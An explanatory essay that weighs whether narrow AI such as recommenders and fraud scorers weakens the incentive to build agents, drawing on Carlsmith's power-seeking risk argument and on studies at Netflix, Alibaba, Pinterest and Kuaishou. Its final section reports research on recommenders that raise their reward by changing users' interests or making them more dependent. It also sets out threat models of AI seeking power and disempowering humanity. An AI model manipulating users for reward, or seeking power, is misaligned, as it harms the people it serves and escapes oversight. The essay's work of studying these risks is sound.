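# The economic value of narrow, non-agentic AI systems

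## The objection from narrow systems, and how economic value is measured

Developers build a narrow AI system for a single kind of task, such as scoring a card payment for fraud, translating a sentence, or predicting tomorrow's wind or the shape of a protein. Most narrow systems are also non-agentic, meaning that they return an output when someone gives them an input but do not make or carry out plans toward an objective in the world. Banks, websites, weather services and laboratories use them every day. They support an objection to one well-known argument that advanced AI could end in catastrophe.

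That argument is about agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act over many steps with little human direction. The objection is that hardly anyone needs agents, because narrow systems already capture most of the gains from AI. For example, a bank that wants to lose less money to card fraud can buy a model that scores each payment from 0 to 1 based on its amount, place and time, and then block the payments that score too high. The model does what the bank needs without having goals or making plans. If most of what people want from AI looks like this, there is little pressure to build planning agents, and a danger that depends on people building them may never arrive.

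### The argument under attack

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the argument as six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gave them short labels:

1. Possibility: it will become technically and financially feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, that plan, and that understand power.
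2. Incentives: people will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than to build versions that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Power-seeking: some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, doing perhaps more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
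5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically cuts the value of humanity's future.

The objection from narrow systems challenges the premise called Incentives, which draws fewer objections than the others. Thorstad surveys ways to resist the argument and finds an objection to every premise except Incentives.

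Carlsmith gave the incentives premise a probability of 80%, assuming the systems are feasible. He gave all six premises together a probability of about 5%, which he raised to above 10% in May 2022. Because the joint figure is the product of the six probabilities, someone who accepted the rest of his 2021 numbers but put incentives at 20% would get a little above 1%. Carlsmith also points out that somebody might build and deploy a dangerous system without any strong incentive, for instance out of scientific curiosity.

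Three properties define the systems in the premises. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, military and business strategy, hacking and persuasion. Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that the models a system plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Such a system could predict about as well as a person can what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

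A fraud-scoring model has none of these properties. It may well beat people at its task, but spotting stolen cards doesn't give anyone much power, and the model neither chooses actions nor represents anything beyond patterns in payments. The weather model is a slightly harder case because it contains a model of part of the world, often a very good one. But it doesn't plan, because it only predicts tomorrow's atmosphere from today's and doesn't search over possible actions for the one whose consequences score best. It therefore lacks strategic awareness too, which Carlsmith defines as a feature of the models a planner uses. Forecasting rain isn't on his list of tasks that bring power either, though weather forecasts do have military uses.

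Whether a system plans depends on its internal processing, not the form of its output. A language model that writes a business plan on request does not qualify just by doing so, because it isn't choosing its output to bring anything about. A system that can only answer questions could qualify if it uses planning to reach its answers. Carlsmith acknowledges that confusion about these concepts is one of the more likely ways for the whole argument to mislead.

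### Narrow and non-agentic come apart

The objection conflates being narrow with being non-agentic. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, is narrow, but it plans its moves using a model of the game. Carlsmith therefore counts it as an agentic planner, though one without strategic awareness, since its model covers only the game. ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot, was broad but not agentic. It could give advice, translate and write code, but it could not take actions online on its own.

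Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat breadth as one of four separate dimensions. The other three are autonomy (how far a system acts without outside direction), goal complexity, and efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings). They rated four systems, with higher numbers meaning more of the property:

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Efficacy |
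|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo driverless car | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

These are judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is clear. The driverless car is the most autonomous system in the table and nearly the least general. The two chatbots are equally general but differ on everything else, because one reasons better and can operate a computer.

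Narrowness is also a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an older scheme with only two levels, narrow and general, in which both protein structure prediction and image generation count as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replaced it with a graded scale.

The incentives premise depends on planning and awareness of power, and breadth matters only indirectly. Revenue from driverless taxis therefore shows that a narrow system can be valuable, but not that the economy can do without planning. If anything, it suggests the opposite. A chatbot that only drafts letters does support the objection, although nobody would call it narrow. Several systems that don't plan individually can also form a planner when someone connects them. Carlsmith's definition explicitly allows for this, so a company that automates its strategy department with a chain of narrow tools may have built an agent.

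### Three readings of the objection

The claim that narrow systems capture most of the gains from AI could mean that they have produced most of AI's economic value so far. This may well be true, but it doesn't refute the incentives premise, because past sales depended partly on what engineers knew how to build. Carlsmith expects systems that lack planning or strategic awareness to play a key role in the economy whatever happens. He writes that the incentives premise would be false only if such systems were "basically the only game in town".

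The claim could also be that narrow systems could deliver most of the value AI can *ever* deliver. Carlsmith considers this possibility as an objection to his own argument. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning at current levels of performance, and perhaps most of the tasks that bring power won't require it either. He adds that specialisation often has advantages, and that the risks of agents may push builders toward other designs. (Eric Drexler has developed the idea furthest, describing advanced AI as a collection of specialised services.) Another of Carlsmith's considerations is now dated. In 2021 he observed that existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, and took this as a possible clue about which systems would matter economically. By April 2025 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel were describing a commercial model that carried out long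 sequences of actions without direct supervision.

Even if narrow systems could supply most of the economic value AI could eventually add, the rest could still be a very strong incentive to build general or agentic systems. For example, if AI could add $10 trillion a year and narrow systems could supply nine-tenths of it, the rest would be worth $1 trillion a year.

The claim that does contradict the incentives premise is that the marginal gain from agents, meaning the extra value they would add once narrow systems are already in use, is too small to justify the cost and risk of building them. If that is true, the incentive to build agents is weak, however large or small the total value. This version of the objection is the one worth testing, but it is also the hardest to test, because figures for what narrow systems are worth don't directly show what agents would add. Carlsmith thinks agents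 would add a lot, mainly because so many of the tasks people want done seem to require planning.

### Measures of value

Published figures for the value of AI measure several different things. Revenue is what buyers pay. It is easy to find and directly affects incentives, since developers build what they expect to sell. Investors' expectations of future profits, which show up in a company's market value, also affect incentives, but no one has received those profits yet. Costs avoided are losses or expenses that a user no longer has, such as through prevented fraud or saved staff time, and they explain why buyers pay.

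Output is the quantity or market value of what a firm, an industry or a country produces. The usual measure for a country is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all final goods and services it produces in a year. GDP leaves out most of the benefit of free services, and it can rise when people become worse off. Nguyen notes in *What is generative AI worth?* that natural disasters can raise GDP through spending on repairs. A storm warning that helps a town avoid those repairs can therefore reduce measured output.

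Consumer surplus is the most users would have been willing to pay for something, minus what they paid. *How much is social media worth?* warns that for free or cheap online services, this surplus may be orders of magnitude larger than the effect on GDP. It never appears on a bill, so economists have to ask people how much they value the service. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) did this in *What is Generative AI Worth?* for generative AI, the models that produce text, images, code and other content. Most of those models are not narrow, but the method is the same for any service.

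In March 2026 the researchers offered each of about 1,900 American users one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random, to give up all such tools for a month. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve up to $500 is the average compensation a user would need, which was $124.50. Multiplying this by 115 million users and twelve months gives a surplus of about $172 billion a year. Nguyen, a member of the same team, reports $183 billion for July 2026 and attributes the growth since March to new users, not higher valuations.

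These numbers are uncertain because the question was hypothetical and the answers were heavily skewed. Half the users would have accepted about $11 or less, so the other half accounts for more than 95% of the total. But 12% refused even $500, the highest amount offered, so the cap probably makes the estimate too low.

A mid-2025 forecast put worldwide consumer spending on these tools at around $14.2 billion for the year, about a twelfth of the surplus in the United States alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare this gap with the economist William Nordhaus's older finding that innovators captured only around 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the later twentieth century. The gap matters for the objection because incentives depend on what builders and buyers expect to gain for themselves. A technology can greatly benefit the public and still be a mediocre business,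 and the reverse also happens.

### Gross and counterfactual value

The counterfactual value of a system is how much more value it provides than whatever people would have used instead. Most advertised figures are for gross value, which doesn't subtract the value of that alternative.

Suppose thieves attempt $100 million of card fraud against a bank in a year. The bank's old hand-written rules would have stopped $60 million of it. A new model stops $75 million and costs $3 million more to run. The vendor can truthfully advertise $75 million of fraud stopped, but the counterfactual value is $12 million (75 − 60 − 3).

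Now the bank adds an agent that investigates suspicious accounts by itself. It stops another $10 million and costs $4 million, so the marginal gain from agents at this bank is $6 million. That gain could not have been worked out from the $75 million or the $12 million. The $25 million that was still getting through limits what an agent can add to fraud control, but not what it can add in jobs that no narrow system does.

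Governments require this sort of comparison for their own spending. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guidance on assessing public projects, requires officials to keep "business as usual" on the shortlist as a benchmark for every other option, even when it fails to meet the project's objectives. Business as usual means what would happen if current arrangements continued. The guidance also tells officials to correct for optimism by raising cost estimates and lowering benefit estimates, and the same correction is sensible when reading a vendor's case study.

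### Estimating what would have happened

The $60 million in the bank example is hard to measure because, once the new model is running, nobody sees what the old rules would have caught.

A randomised trial avoids this problem. The bank assigns a random half of its cards to the new model, keeps the other half on the old rules, and compares losses. Because chance alone decided which cards got the new model, a large difference between the groups is very likely due to the model. But trials tend to be short, and they miss effects that appear only when everybody uses a system.

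Often the system wasn't assigned by lottery, and a difference-in-differences study instead compares the change over time in a group that got the system with the change in a group that didn't. Suppose the bank introduces the model in one region, and fraud losses there fall from $10 to $6 per $10,000 of spending. In a region that kept the old rules, they fall from $9 to $8. The model's estimated saving is the $4 drop minus the $1 drop, or $3 per $10,000 of spending. Subtracting the $1 removes the effect of anything that lowered fraud in both regions, such as better policing.

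Economists often use this design on natural experiments, where an outside event gives a technology to one group but not another. In written testimony to a US Senate committee, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart (2026) lists natural experiments, randomised trials and adoption surveys as sources of evidence on generative AI.

The design assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new system, and no one can check this completely. It also fails when the system affects the comparison group. If thieves respond to the new model by moving to the region that still has the old rules, losses there go up, and the model looks better than it is. The same problem can distort a randomised trial if thieves learn which cards are easier to exploit.

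## Recommendation and advertisement ranking

Companies that rank films, products and advertisements know a lot about how much value their systems add, because a website can run a randomised trial by showing different pages to different visitors. They publish only some of what they know, but outsiders can still compare these systems with a plausible replacement, a comparison that is rarely possible for commercial AI.

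### How a ranking pipeline works

A recommender picks the few items a person sees first from a catalogue of thousands or even billions. Scoring every item carefully for every visitor would take too long, so large systems work in stages. According to Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026), the ad system behind Facebook and Instagram has to retrieve and rank thousands of ads within milliseconds.

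The first stage is retrieval, in which a method that needs little computation narrows the catalogue to a manageable set of candidates. Many systems represent each user and each item as a list of numbers and look for the items whose numbers best match the user's. For example, each list might have two numbers, one for comedy and one for horror. A user with (0.9, 0.1) and a comedy with (0.8, 0.0) have a match score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.0 = 0.72, while the same user's score with a horror film at (0.1, 0.9) is 0.18. Real lists are much longer, and their numbers have no labels. Matrix factorisation, a standard older method, learns these lists from a large table of who watched or bought what.

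Next, a more accurate model predicts how likely the user is to click on, watch or buy each candidate. Meta splits this work between two models. A large one processes thousands of the user's past actions in the background and stores a summary. When the page loads, a smaller one combines that summary with the user's latest actions and the candidate ad. The large model doesn't use the ads as input, so it can run before the candidate ads are known.

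A formula then turns the predictions into one score. For online shops, PPC Land's *Alibaba ranking model gains 0.36% GMV in 41-day A/B test* gives the conventional formula as the chance of a click, times the chance of a purchase after a click, times the expected value of the order. A video service might instead give 1 point when a user starts a video and 4 more when the user finishes it. The score is the expected number of points:

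| Video | Chance of starting | Chance of finishing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10% | 6% | 0.10 + 4 × 0.06 = 0.34 |
| Comedy special | 20% | 2% | 0.20 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.28 |
| Action film | 8% | 4% | 0.08 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.24 |

The documentary ranks first. If only starts counted, the comedy special would rank first by a wide margin, even though nine in ten people who start it give up. The model estimates the probabilities, but people at the company choose the weights, usually by testing several sets and keeping the one that performs best.

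The final ordering may also need variety. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, describe a homepage with about 40 rows of up to 75 videos each. Several rankers fill the rows, and another algorithm chooses and orders the rows for variety, because members' moods change and households share accounts.

The pipeline only predicts how a user will respond to each item and sorts the items, so it does no agentic planning. However, some companies now use reinforcement learning to train recommenders toward longer-term goals.

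### The auction for advertisements

Ads need one more ingredient, which is what the advertiser will pay. When advertisers bid an amount per click, the platform multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a click to get the ad's expected value each time it appears. Suppose three advertisers compete for one space:

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted chance of a click | Bid × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
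| Bookshop | $0.80 | 4% | $0.032 |
| Insurer | $5.00 | 0.5% | $0.025 |
| Shoe shop | $2.00 | 1% | $0.020 |

The bookshop wins even though its bid is the lowest. In one common design, it pays the lowest price per click that matches the runner-up's score. That price is $0.025 ÷ 0.04, or about 63 cents, so the platform expects to earn $25 per thousand showings.

Now suppose the model wrongly predicts a 2% chance for the bookshop. The bookshop's score drops to $0.016 and the insurer wins, paying $0.020 ÷ 0.005 = $4 per click. The platform now expects $20 per thousand showings instead of $25, and users see an ad they are an eighth as likely to click. Real auctions often include other terms, such as a measure of ad quality, but platforms have the same basic reason to pay for better predictions.

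### What Netflix's recommender adds

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who worked at Netflix, reported in 2015 that its recommender influenced about 80% of the hours people streamed, with search accounting for the rest. The 80% includes many hours that people would still have watched if Netflix had shown everyone the same list of hits.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated the counterfactual value. They built a model in which each user, each day, picks one title or watches nothing. The attraction of a title, *v*, is the match between the title and the user's taste, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The model infers taste from what the user has already watched, and the bonus depends on the title and on where it appears on the page. After adding a random term for everything else that affects the choice, the chance of picking title *j* is

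exp(*v*ⱼ) ÷ (1 + the sum of exp(*v*) over all titles),

where the 1 stands for watching nothing.

Suppose a service has only two titles, each with *v* = 0. The user has a one-in-three chance of choosing each title and the same chance of watching nothing. If a recommendation adds 1.1 to the first title's *v*, the exponential of that *v* rises from 1 to about 3, and the title's chance of being chosen rises to 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. The chances of choosing the other title and of watching nothing each fall to 20%. The recommended title gains about 27 percentage points, but half of that comes from the other title, so the chance that the user watches anything rises by only about 13 points, from 67% to 80%.

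The researchers fitted the model to 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about 2 million American users, who could choose from about 7,000 titles. The main difficulty was that Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway. But its system also adds some randomness to its recommendations, so users who look alike to the system sometimes get different ones. The researchers used those differences to estimate the bonus.

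They then checked the model against a randomised experiment. For five weeks, Netflix varied how often eight groups of about a million users each were shown certain kinds of title relative to others, such as scripted versus unscripted shows. The researchers measured how much viewing moved to other titles, and how much stopped altogether, when titles became less prominent. The model's predicted shifts had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones.

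In simulations with the model, replacing the current recommender with matrix factorisation reduced engagement, the chance that a user watches something on a given day, by 4%. Showing everyone the most popular titles reduced it by 12%, and random recommendations reduced it by 16%. Popularity ranking also concentrated viewing on far fewer titles.

These losses are simulated, and the experiment supports them only indirectly because it changed recommendations about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, which is much less than replacing the whole system would. The matrix factorisation in the simulation was a basic, untuned version, so a good version might lose less than 4%. However, Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low, because the simulated users keep trusting recommendations that have got worse. Five of the six authors worked at Netflix and hold a financial stake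 in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

The study also separates the effect of good matching from the effect of exposure alone. Users who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than average users who aren't. Selection accounts for 51.3% of this gap, because the users who got the recommendation were more likely to watch the title anyway. Exposure, the lift from showing the title to an average user, accounts for 6.8%. Targeting, the extra lift from showing it to users who respond more strongly than average, accounts for the remaining 41.9%.

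Zielnicki and colleagues add selection to targeting and attribute 93% of the gap to how well the recommender identifies the right users. That fairly describes who sees what, but recommending doesn't cause selection. Without selection, the recommendation accounts for 48.7% of the gap, and targeting makes up 86% of that part, so targeting still matters far more than exposure. Targeting helps moderately popular titles most, since the biggest hits appeal to almost everyone and the smallest titles may be too niche to target.

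Netflix's best-known estimate of the value of personalisation and recommendations is older and much less well supported. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that together they saved the company more than $1 billion a year by reducing cancellations, but did not show how they calculated this. The figure could be right. Netflix had 65 million members, so cutting the monthly cancellation rate by one percentage point would keep about 650,000 members a month, or 7.8 million a year. A $1 billion saving would then be about $128 per member kept, and the paper credits recommendations with a cut of several points. But it does not show how much of that cut a simple list of popular titles would have achieved.

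A 12% loss of engagement also doesn't translate directly into dollars. Netflix often finds changes that increase viewing without detectably affecting cancellations, and others that only move viewing from one part of the service to another. Zielnicki and colleagues say that, on internal estimates, going back to matrix factorisation now would cost about as much as the 2015 figures imply for going from matrix factorisation back to popularity ranking, but they don't publish the amount.

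### The Alibaba experiment

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2023) worked with Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, to measure the loss from worse recommendations directly. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* describes their experiment on 555,800 customers, whom Alibaba randomly split into two groups. For one group, the homepage recommender kept using personal data such as age, past clicks and past purchases. For the other, it had only data about products and sellers, so it recommended whatever was popular.

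The experiment took place on one ordinary day in the summer of 2019. A second paper on it, *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), reports that the share of recommended products that customers clicked fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, and that sales through the homepage recommendations fell by 81%. CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun teaches, says that the number of different products on the homepage dropped from 4 million to around 280,000, and that smaller sellers lost 90% of their homepage sales, compared with 79% for leading sellers.

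Alibaba's 81% loss is not directly comparable with Netflix's 4% or 12%. The 12% for popularity ranking is the closer comparison, because the 4% compares two systems that both personalise. But the 12% covers viewing anywhere on Netflix, including titles that people find by searching, while the 81% covers only purchases through one part of Alibaba's app. The 81% therefore counts a sale as lost even if the customer left the homepage and bought the same product through search.

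Many customers turned to search instead. The group with worse recommendations bought about 6% more through search, which had the same quality for both groups. This offset much of the 81% fall in sales through recommendations, because search accounted for 87% of the two channels' combined sales. Combined sales fell by only about 5%. That figure is uncertain because a few large purchases can change the search total a lot, and the data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of around 11%. The number of orders, which is less noisy, fell by about 9%.

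| System | Replacement | Outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix (simulated) | Matrix factorisation | Chance of watching anything that day | −4% |
| Netflix (simulated) | Popularity | Chance of watching anything that day | −12% |
| Alibaba (measured) | Popularity | Sales through homepage recommendations | −81% |
| Alibaba (measured) | Popularity | Orders through homepage and search | −9% |
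| Alibaba (measured) | Popularity | Sales through homepage and search | −5% |

So Alibaba's and Netflix's results are fairly close once the outcome includes what people do instead. The comparison is rough because buying shoes differs from watching a film, and Alibaba's recommender has far more to sort through, with two billion listings compared with Netflix's 7,000 titles.

The long-run loss could be larger or smaller than the one-day loss. One day is too short for customers to learn that the homepage has become useless and either go straight to search or leave for another shop. Some may also have bought the same thing the next day. The Netflix model used five weeks of data, but it also leaves out users who gradually lose patience and cancel.

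### Gains from better advertising models

Removing personalisation shows roughly what the whole system is worth. A company deciding whether to build a better model cares about the gain from the next improvement, which is usually much smaller. For example, the Alibaba ranking model in PPC Land's report raised sales by 0.36% over 41 days compared with the conventional formula, which uses the probability of a click, the probability of a purchase and the order value.

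Meta reports larger gains for ads. In August 2026 it said that its new way of modelling users' past actions, along with other model improvements, had raised conversions (actions an advertiser wants, such as purchases) by a cumulative 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. Earlier that year, Meta (2026) credited a single new ranking model with 3% more conversions and a 5% higher click-through rate on Instagram "for targeted users". According to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*, tests of a new ranking model in the third quarter of 2025 had shown a gain of more than 2% on Instagram. These figures may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total gain.

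A gain of a few percent across all Instagram advertising is worth a lot of money. But Meta doesn't describe the tests behind the August figures or say how much of the gain came from the new approach alone. It also has an interest in telling advertisers that its ads work.

More importantly, a conversion may be a sale that would have happened without the ad. The people most likely to buy shoes after seeing an ad include those who were already about to buy them. A model that gets better at predicting purchases may find more of these people, which raises conversions even if the shop sells few extra shoes. The Netflix study has the same selection problem. And when an ad does change someone's mind, the shop may be taking the sale from a rival, so the advertiser's gain overstates the gain to the economy.

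These results give companies a reason to keep investing in narrow systems, whatever the gain to the economy. Meta found that its ad model's accuracy improves by about the same amount each time its computing power is multiplied by a given factor, as happens with large language models, and saw no sign of the improvement stopping. This supports part of the objection to the incentives premise, because a very profitable business can keep using more computing power without building agents. But these comparisons are all between ranking systems, and none includes an agent, such as one that does someone's shopping.

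### Do users benefit?

Engagement and sales are good measures of what a company gets from a recommender. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argue that at Netflix these measures also reflect what users get. They consider maximising revenue "fairly equivalent" to maximising the value members derive from the service, because the company's revenue comes from monthly fees and members can easily cancel.

Better recommendations can raise Netflix's revenue, but the link is loose. Everyone on the same plan pays the same fee, so making the service much better for a devoted member earns Netflix nothing extra unless that member tells friends about it. Effects on cancellations are also hard to detect. When half the members in a trial stay, Netflix needs about 2 million people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points. Netflix therefore relies heavily on viewing time, which is strongly correlated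 with staying. But people can watch for as many hours on an evening they regret as on one they enjoy. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt acknowledge a similar problem with other measures. If people start watching sooner, the choices may have improved, or the page may have given them too little information to hold out for something better.

The argument is weaker for services funded by advertising, because their users have no subscription to cancel. Such a service can profit from an extra hour of scrolling even if the user would rather have spent it sleeping. Even for Netflix, Zielnicki and colleagues make no precise claim about consumer welfare, because the same increase in viewing could come from mechanisms that affect users differently.

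Some experiments look more directly at what shoppers gain. Wan, Kumar and Li (2023), in *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?*, ran a randomised trial of a recommender that suggests items based on what other customers viewed or bought. The published version, *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search?*, reports evidence that the recommendations helped people find lower prices and products closer to their tastes, especially for types of product where prices and tastes vary more. Shoppers also used the site's other search tools less, so the recommender partly replaced help they already had.

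An online shop controls its ranking and can steer people toward whatever earns it the most. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* examines this possibility using a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer replaced its bestseller ranking with a personalised one. Shoppers searched more and bought more with the personalised ranking, but neither result rules out steering. People may search more because the list is full of things they like, or because the product they want is further down. They may also buy more when the shop promotes its most profitable products, if those products are tempting enough.

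The Alibaba experiment contains evidence for both views. When the homepage stopped showing people the types of product they usually clicked on, they searched for those products more and typed longer, more specific queries. This extra effort suggests that the recommendations had been useful. But the popularity ranking also showed people about four times as many furniture and grocery products as before, and searches in those categories rose, even among people who had shown little interest in them. Yuan and colleagues conclude that recommendations partly create the demand they serve. A purchase that starts this way may still make the buyer better off, but the sale alone doesn't show whether it did.

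## Recommenders trained to hold users over the long term

If recommendations partly create the demand they serve, what a website shows today affects what its users click on next week. The rankers described so far mostly account for only the immediate response. Some companies instead train recommenders on what users do over a whole session or several months. These systems are still narrow, since they only pick videos or posts. But they pick partly for later effects, as a planner would, which makes them a borderline case of agency. They also show whether commercial pressure pushes a narrow system toward becoming an agent.

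### From the next click to the whole session

The usual method is reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that maximise reward added up over time. In recommendation, the state is what the system knows about the user at a given moment, such as the last few items and how the user responded to them. The action is the item it recommends. The reward is a number for the user's response, for example 1 for a click and 0 for anything else. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the further away it is. Training looks for the policy, meaning the rule for choosing an action in each state, that gives the highest expected value of

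r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …,

where r₀ is the reward for the current recommendation, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. If γ is 0, only the current response counts, and the system is an ordinary next-click ranker.

Suppose a video app will make two recommendations, and the first one affects how the user responds to the second:

| First video | Chance of a click now | Chance of a click on the second video | Total with γ = 0.9 |
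|---|---|---|---|
| Prank clip | 50% | 20% | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.68 |
| Cooking lesson | 40% | 60% | 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.94 |

The next-click ranker shows the prank clip, while the long-term ranker shows the cooking lesson because people who watch it often want the next lesson. Both would make the same choice if γ were below 0.25. The user probably benefits from the cooking lesson too, but the formula would give the same total to a health scare that left people too anxious to stop watching.

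A system can get to 0.94 in two ways. It can use a model of the user to simulate what would happen after each video. Or it can learn from experience that cooking lessons tend to lead to more clicks, store one number for the long-term value of showing them, and look that number up later. Only the first is planning in the ordinary sense, and almost all the systems that companies have tested on real users rely on the second.

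### What companies have built

YouTube was an early large user of the approach. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a system designed to maximise each user's long-term satisfaction, inferred from signals such as clicks and watch time. A neural network condensed the user's history into a list of numbers and used it to give each of millions of videos a probability. Training raised the probability of recommendations that had led to high rewards, including rewards from later videos.

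The new recommender had to learn from logs of what older recommenders had shown, which biases the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simple simulation of the problem. Ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old recommender shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. A learner that doesn't correct for this favours the middle items, which have a fair reward and plenty of examples. If the learner gives more weight to examples of items the old recommender rarely showed, it finds the best item.

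Chen and colleagues report that this correction and others helped in live experiments. However, each improved version became the control for the next, so the gains can't be added together, according to the survey. The first version was also already a reinforcement learner, so the experiments don't measure how much YouTube gained over a next-click ranker. When someone opened the site, the system condensed their history and looked up the best-matching videos without planning, as an ordinary retrieval system does.

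Pinterest, a website for finding and saving images, has pursued the same goal without reinforcement learning. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, argue that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and that its rewards may not carry over from one part of a site to another. They kept the ordinary predictive model and added later engagement to what it predicts. For each image in the logs, a program adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots the user made afterwards in the session, giving less weight to later ones. The model learns to predict this total, and its prediction goes into the ranking score alongside the usual predictions of immediate responses.

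Wang and colleagues decided which later actions to reward by studying people who rarely used the site and looking for behaviour that came before a lasting increase in activity. Saving images and exploring related ones were signs of a coming increase, but skimming many topics was a bad sign once they allowed for how many images each person had seen.

In live tests lasting three to four weeks, rewarding deeper sessions raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36% and total time spent by 0.10%. Another test penalised images that people opened and left within a second. The homepage figures improved, but over a longer period less regular users became less active. Lowering the limit to half a second for those users worked better. This system predicts a long-term reward with an ordinary model and does no planning.

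Another Pinterest team did use reinforcement learning, for a video feed. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) turns the existing ranker into a simulator of users. The learner recommends a video, the ranker predicts whether the user would save it, watch it, hide it or leave, and the simulator adds that response to the user's history. This repeats until the simulated user leaves. The learner then uses Q-learning to estimate, from many such sessions, the long-term value of showing each video in each state.

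The reward was the predicted chance of a save, and the discount factor γ was 0.75. A save ten videos later counted only about 6% as much as an immediate one (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06), so "long-term" means the next few videos. In a live test on 40 million users, people watched 8.85% more videos, saved 3.69% more, and watched 15.81% more for at least 10 seconds.

These gains are far larger than the ones Wang and colleagues found, but the control was weaker. It ranked videos only by the predicted chance of an immediate save, whereas commercial rankers usually combine several predictions. Adding a prediction of watch time to the control might have produced some of the gain without reinforcement learning. RecoMind uses its simulator only for training. In live use it scores each candidate once and picks the highest, so it doesn't look ahead either.

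*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao et al., 2025) describes the model with the longest horizon, developed at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. It was trained on relationships between viewers and video makers, which can take months to develop from a first click to following someone and paying for virtual gifts. In an offline simulation, an ordinary ranker had the highest click rate, 59%, but its sessions lasted about 2 requests. The new model's click rate was 50%, and its sessions lasted nearly 13 requests.

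The gains in live tests were much smaller, except for revenue. On the company's Kwai live-streaming feed, a test with more than 20 million users raised revenue by 39%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%. The interval is probably wide because few people send gifts and some spend far more than others. On the Kuaishou short-video feed, watch time rose by 0.13% and the share of users who came back each week rose by 0.02%. Li and colleagues consider even the 0.02% increase important for a company of that size.

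Kuaishou's system includes a model that predicts the next state of a relationship. The logs often don't go back far enough to link one interaction with the next, so the model's predictions fill these gaps in the training data. Li and colleagues explicitly distinguish this from learning how users behave in order to plan.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from the Russian internet company VK that recommends music. The system can simulate how a listener would respond to future tracks and then choose the track with the highest predicted total reward. More simulation led to higher predicted rewards, but those predictions came from a model of listeners, and the researchers tested the system only on past data. They also argue that some deployed recommenders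 that use reinforcement learning, such as OneRec, learn to match an existing ranker rather than optimise long-term reward.

### Gains from changing the user

A recommender that gets credit for later engagement can earn it by finding things the user will like, or by changing the user into someone easier to please. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning system will start changing its users in this way. They point out that it isn't always bad for an algorithm to change the data it later receives. For example, a collision warning that works changes its later data by preventing crashes.

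One of their tests is a game in which a single player chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A learner trained to maximize only the current round's score should defect, and ordinary policy-gradient learners did. The researchers then trained many learners side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, even though each was still trained only on the current round's score. Q-learning produced cooperation in three of five runs even without this selection.

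Krueger and colleagues built a toy news website and programmed its simulated readers to become more interested in whatever they were shown. The same kind of selection made the recommender more accurate and also changed readers' interests faster and further. This shows that selection can amplify a change in interests, but the change itself was an assumption of the simulation.

Companies often build several versions of an ordinary ranker, keep the one that retains the most users over a month, and use it as the starting point for the next round. Even if every version predicts only the next click, this process could favour versions that make users more predictable or more dependent on the site.

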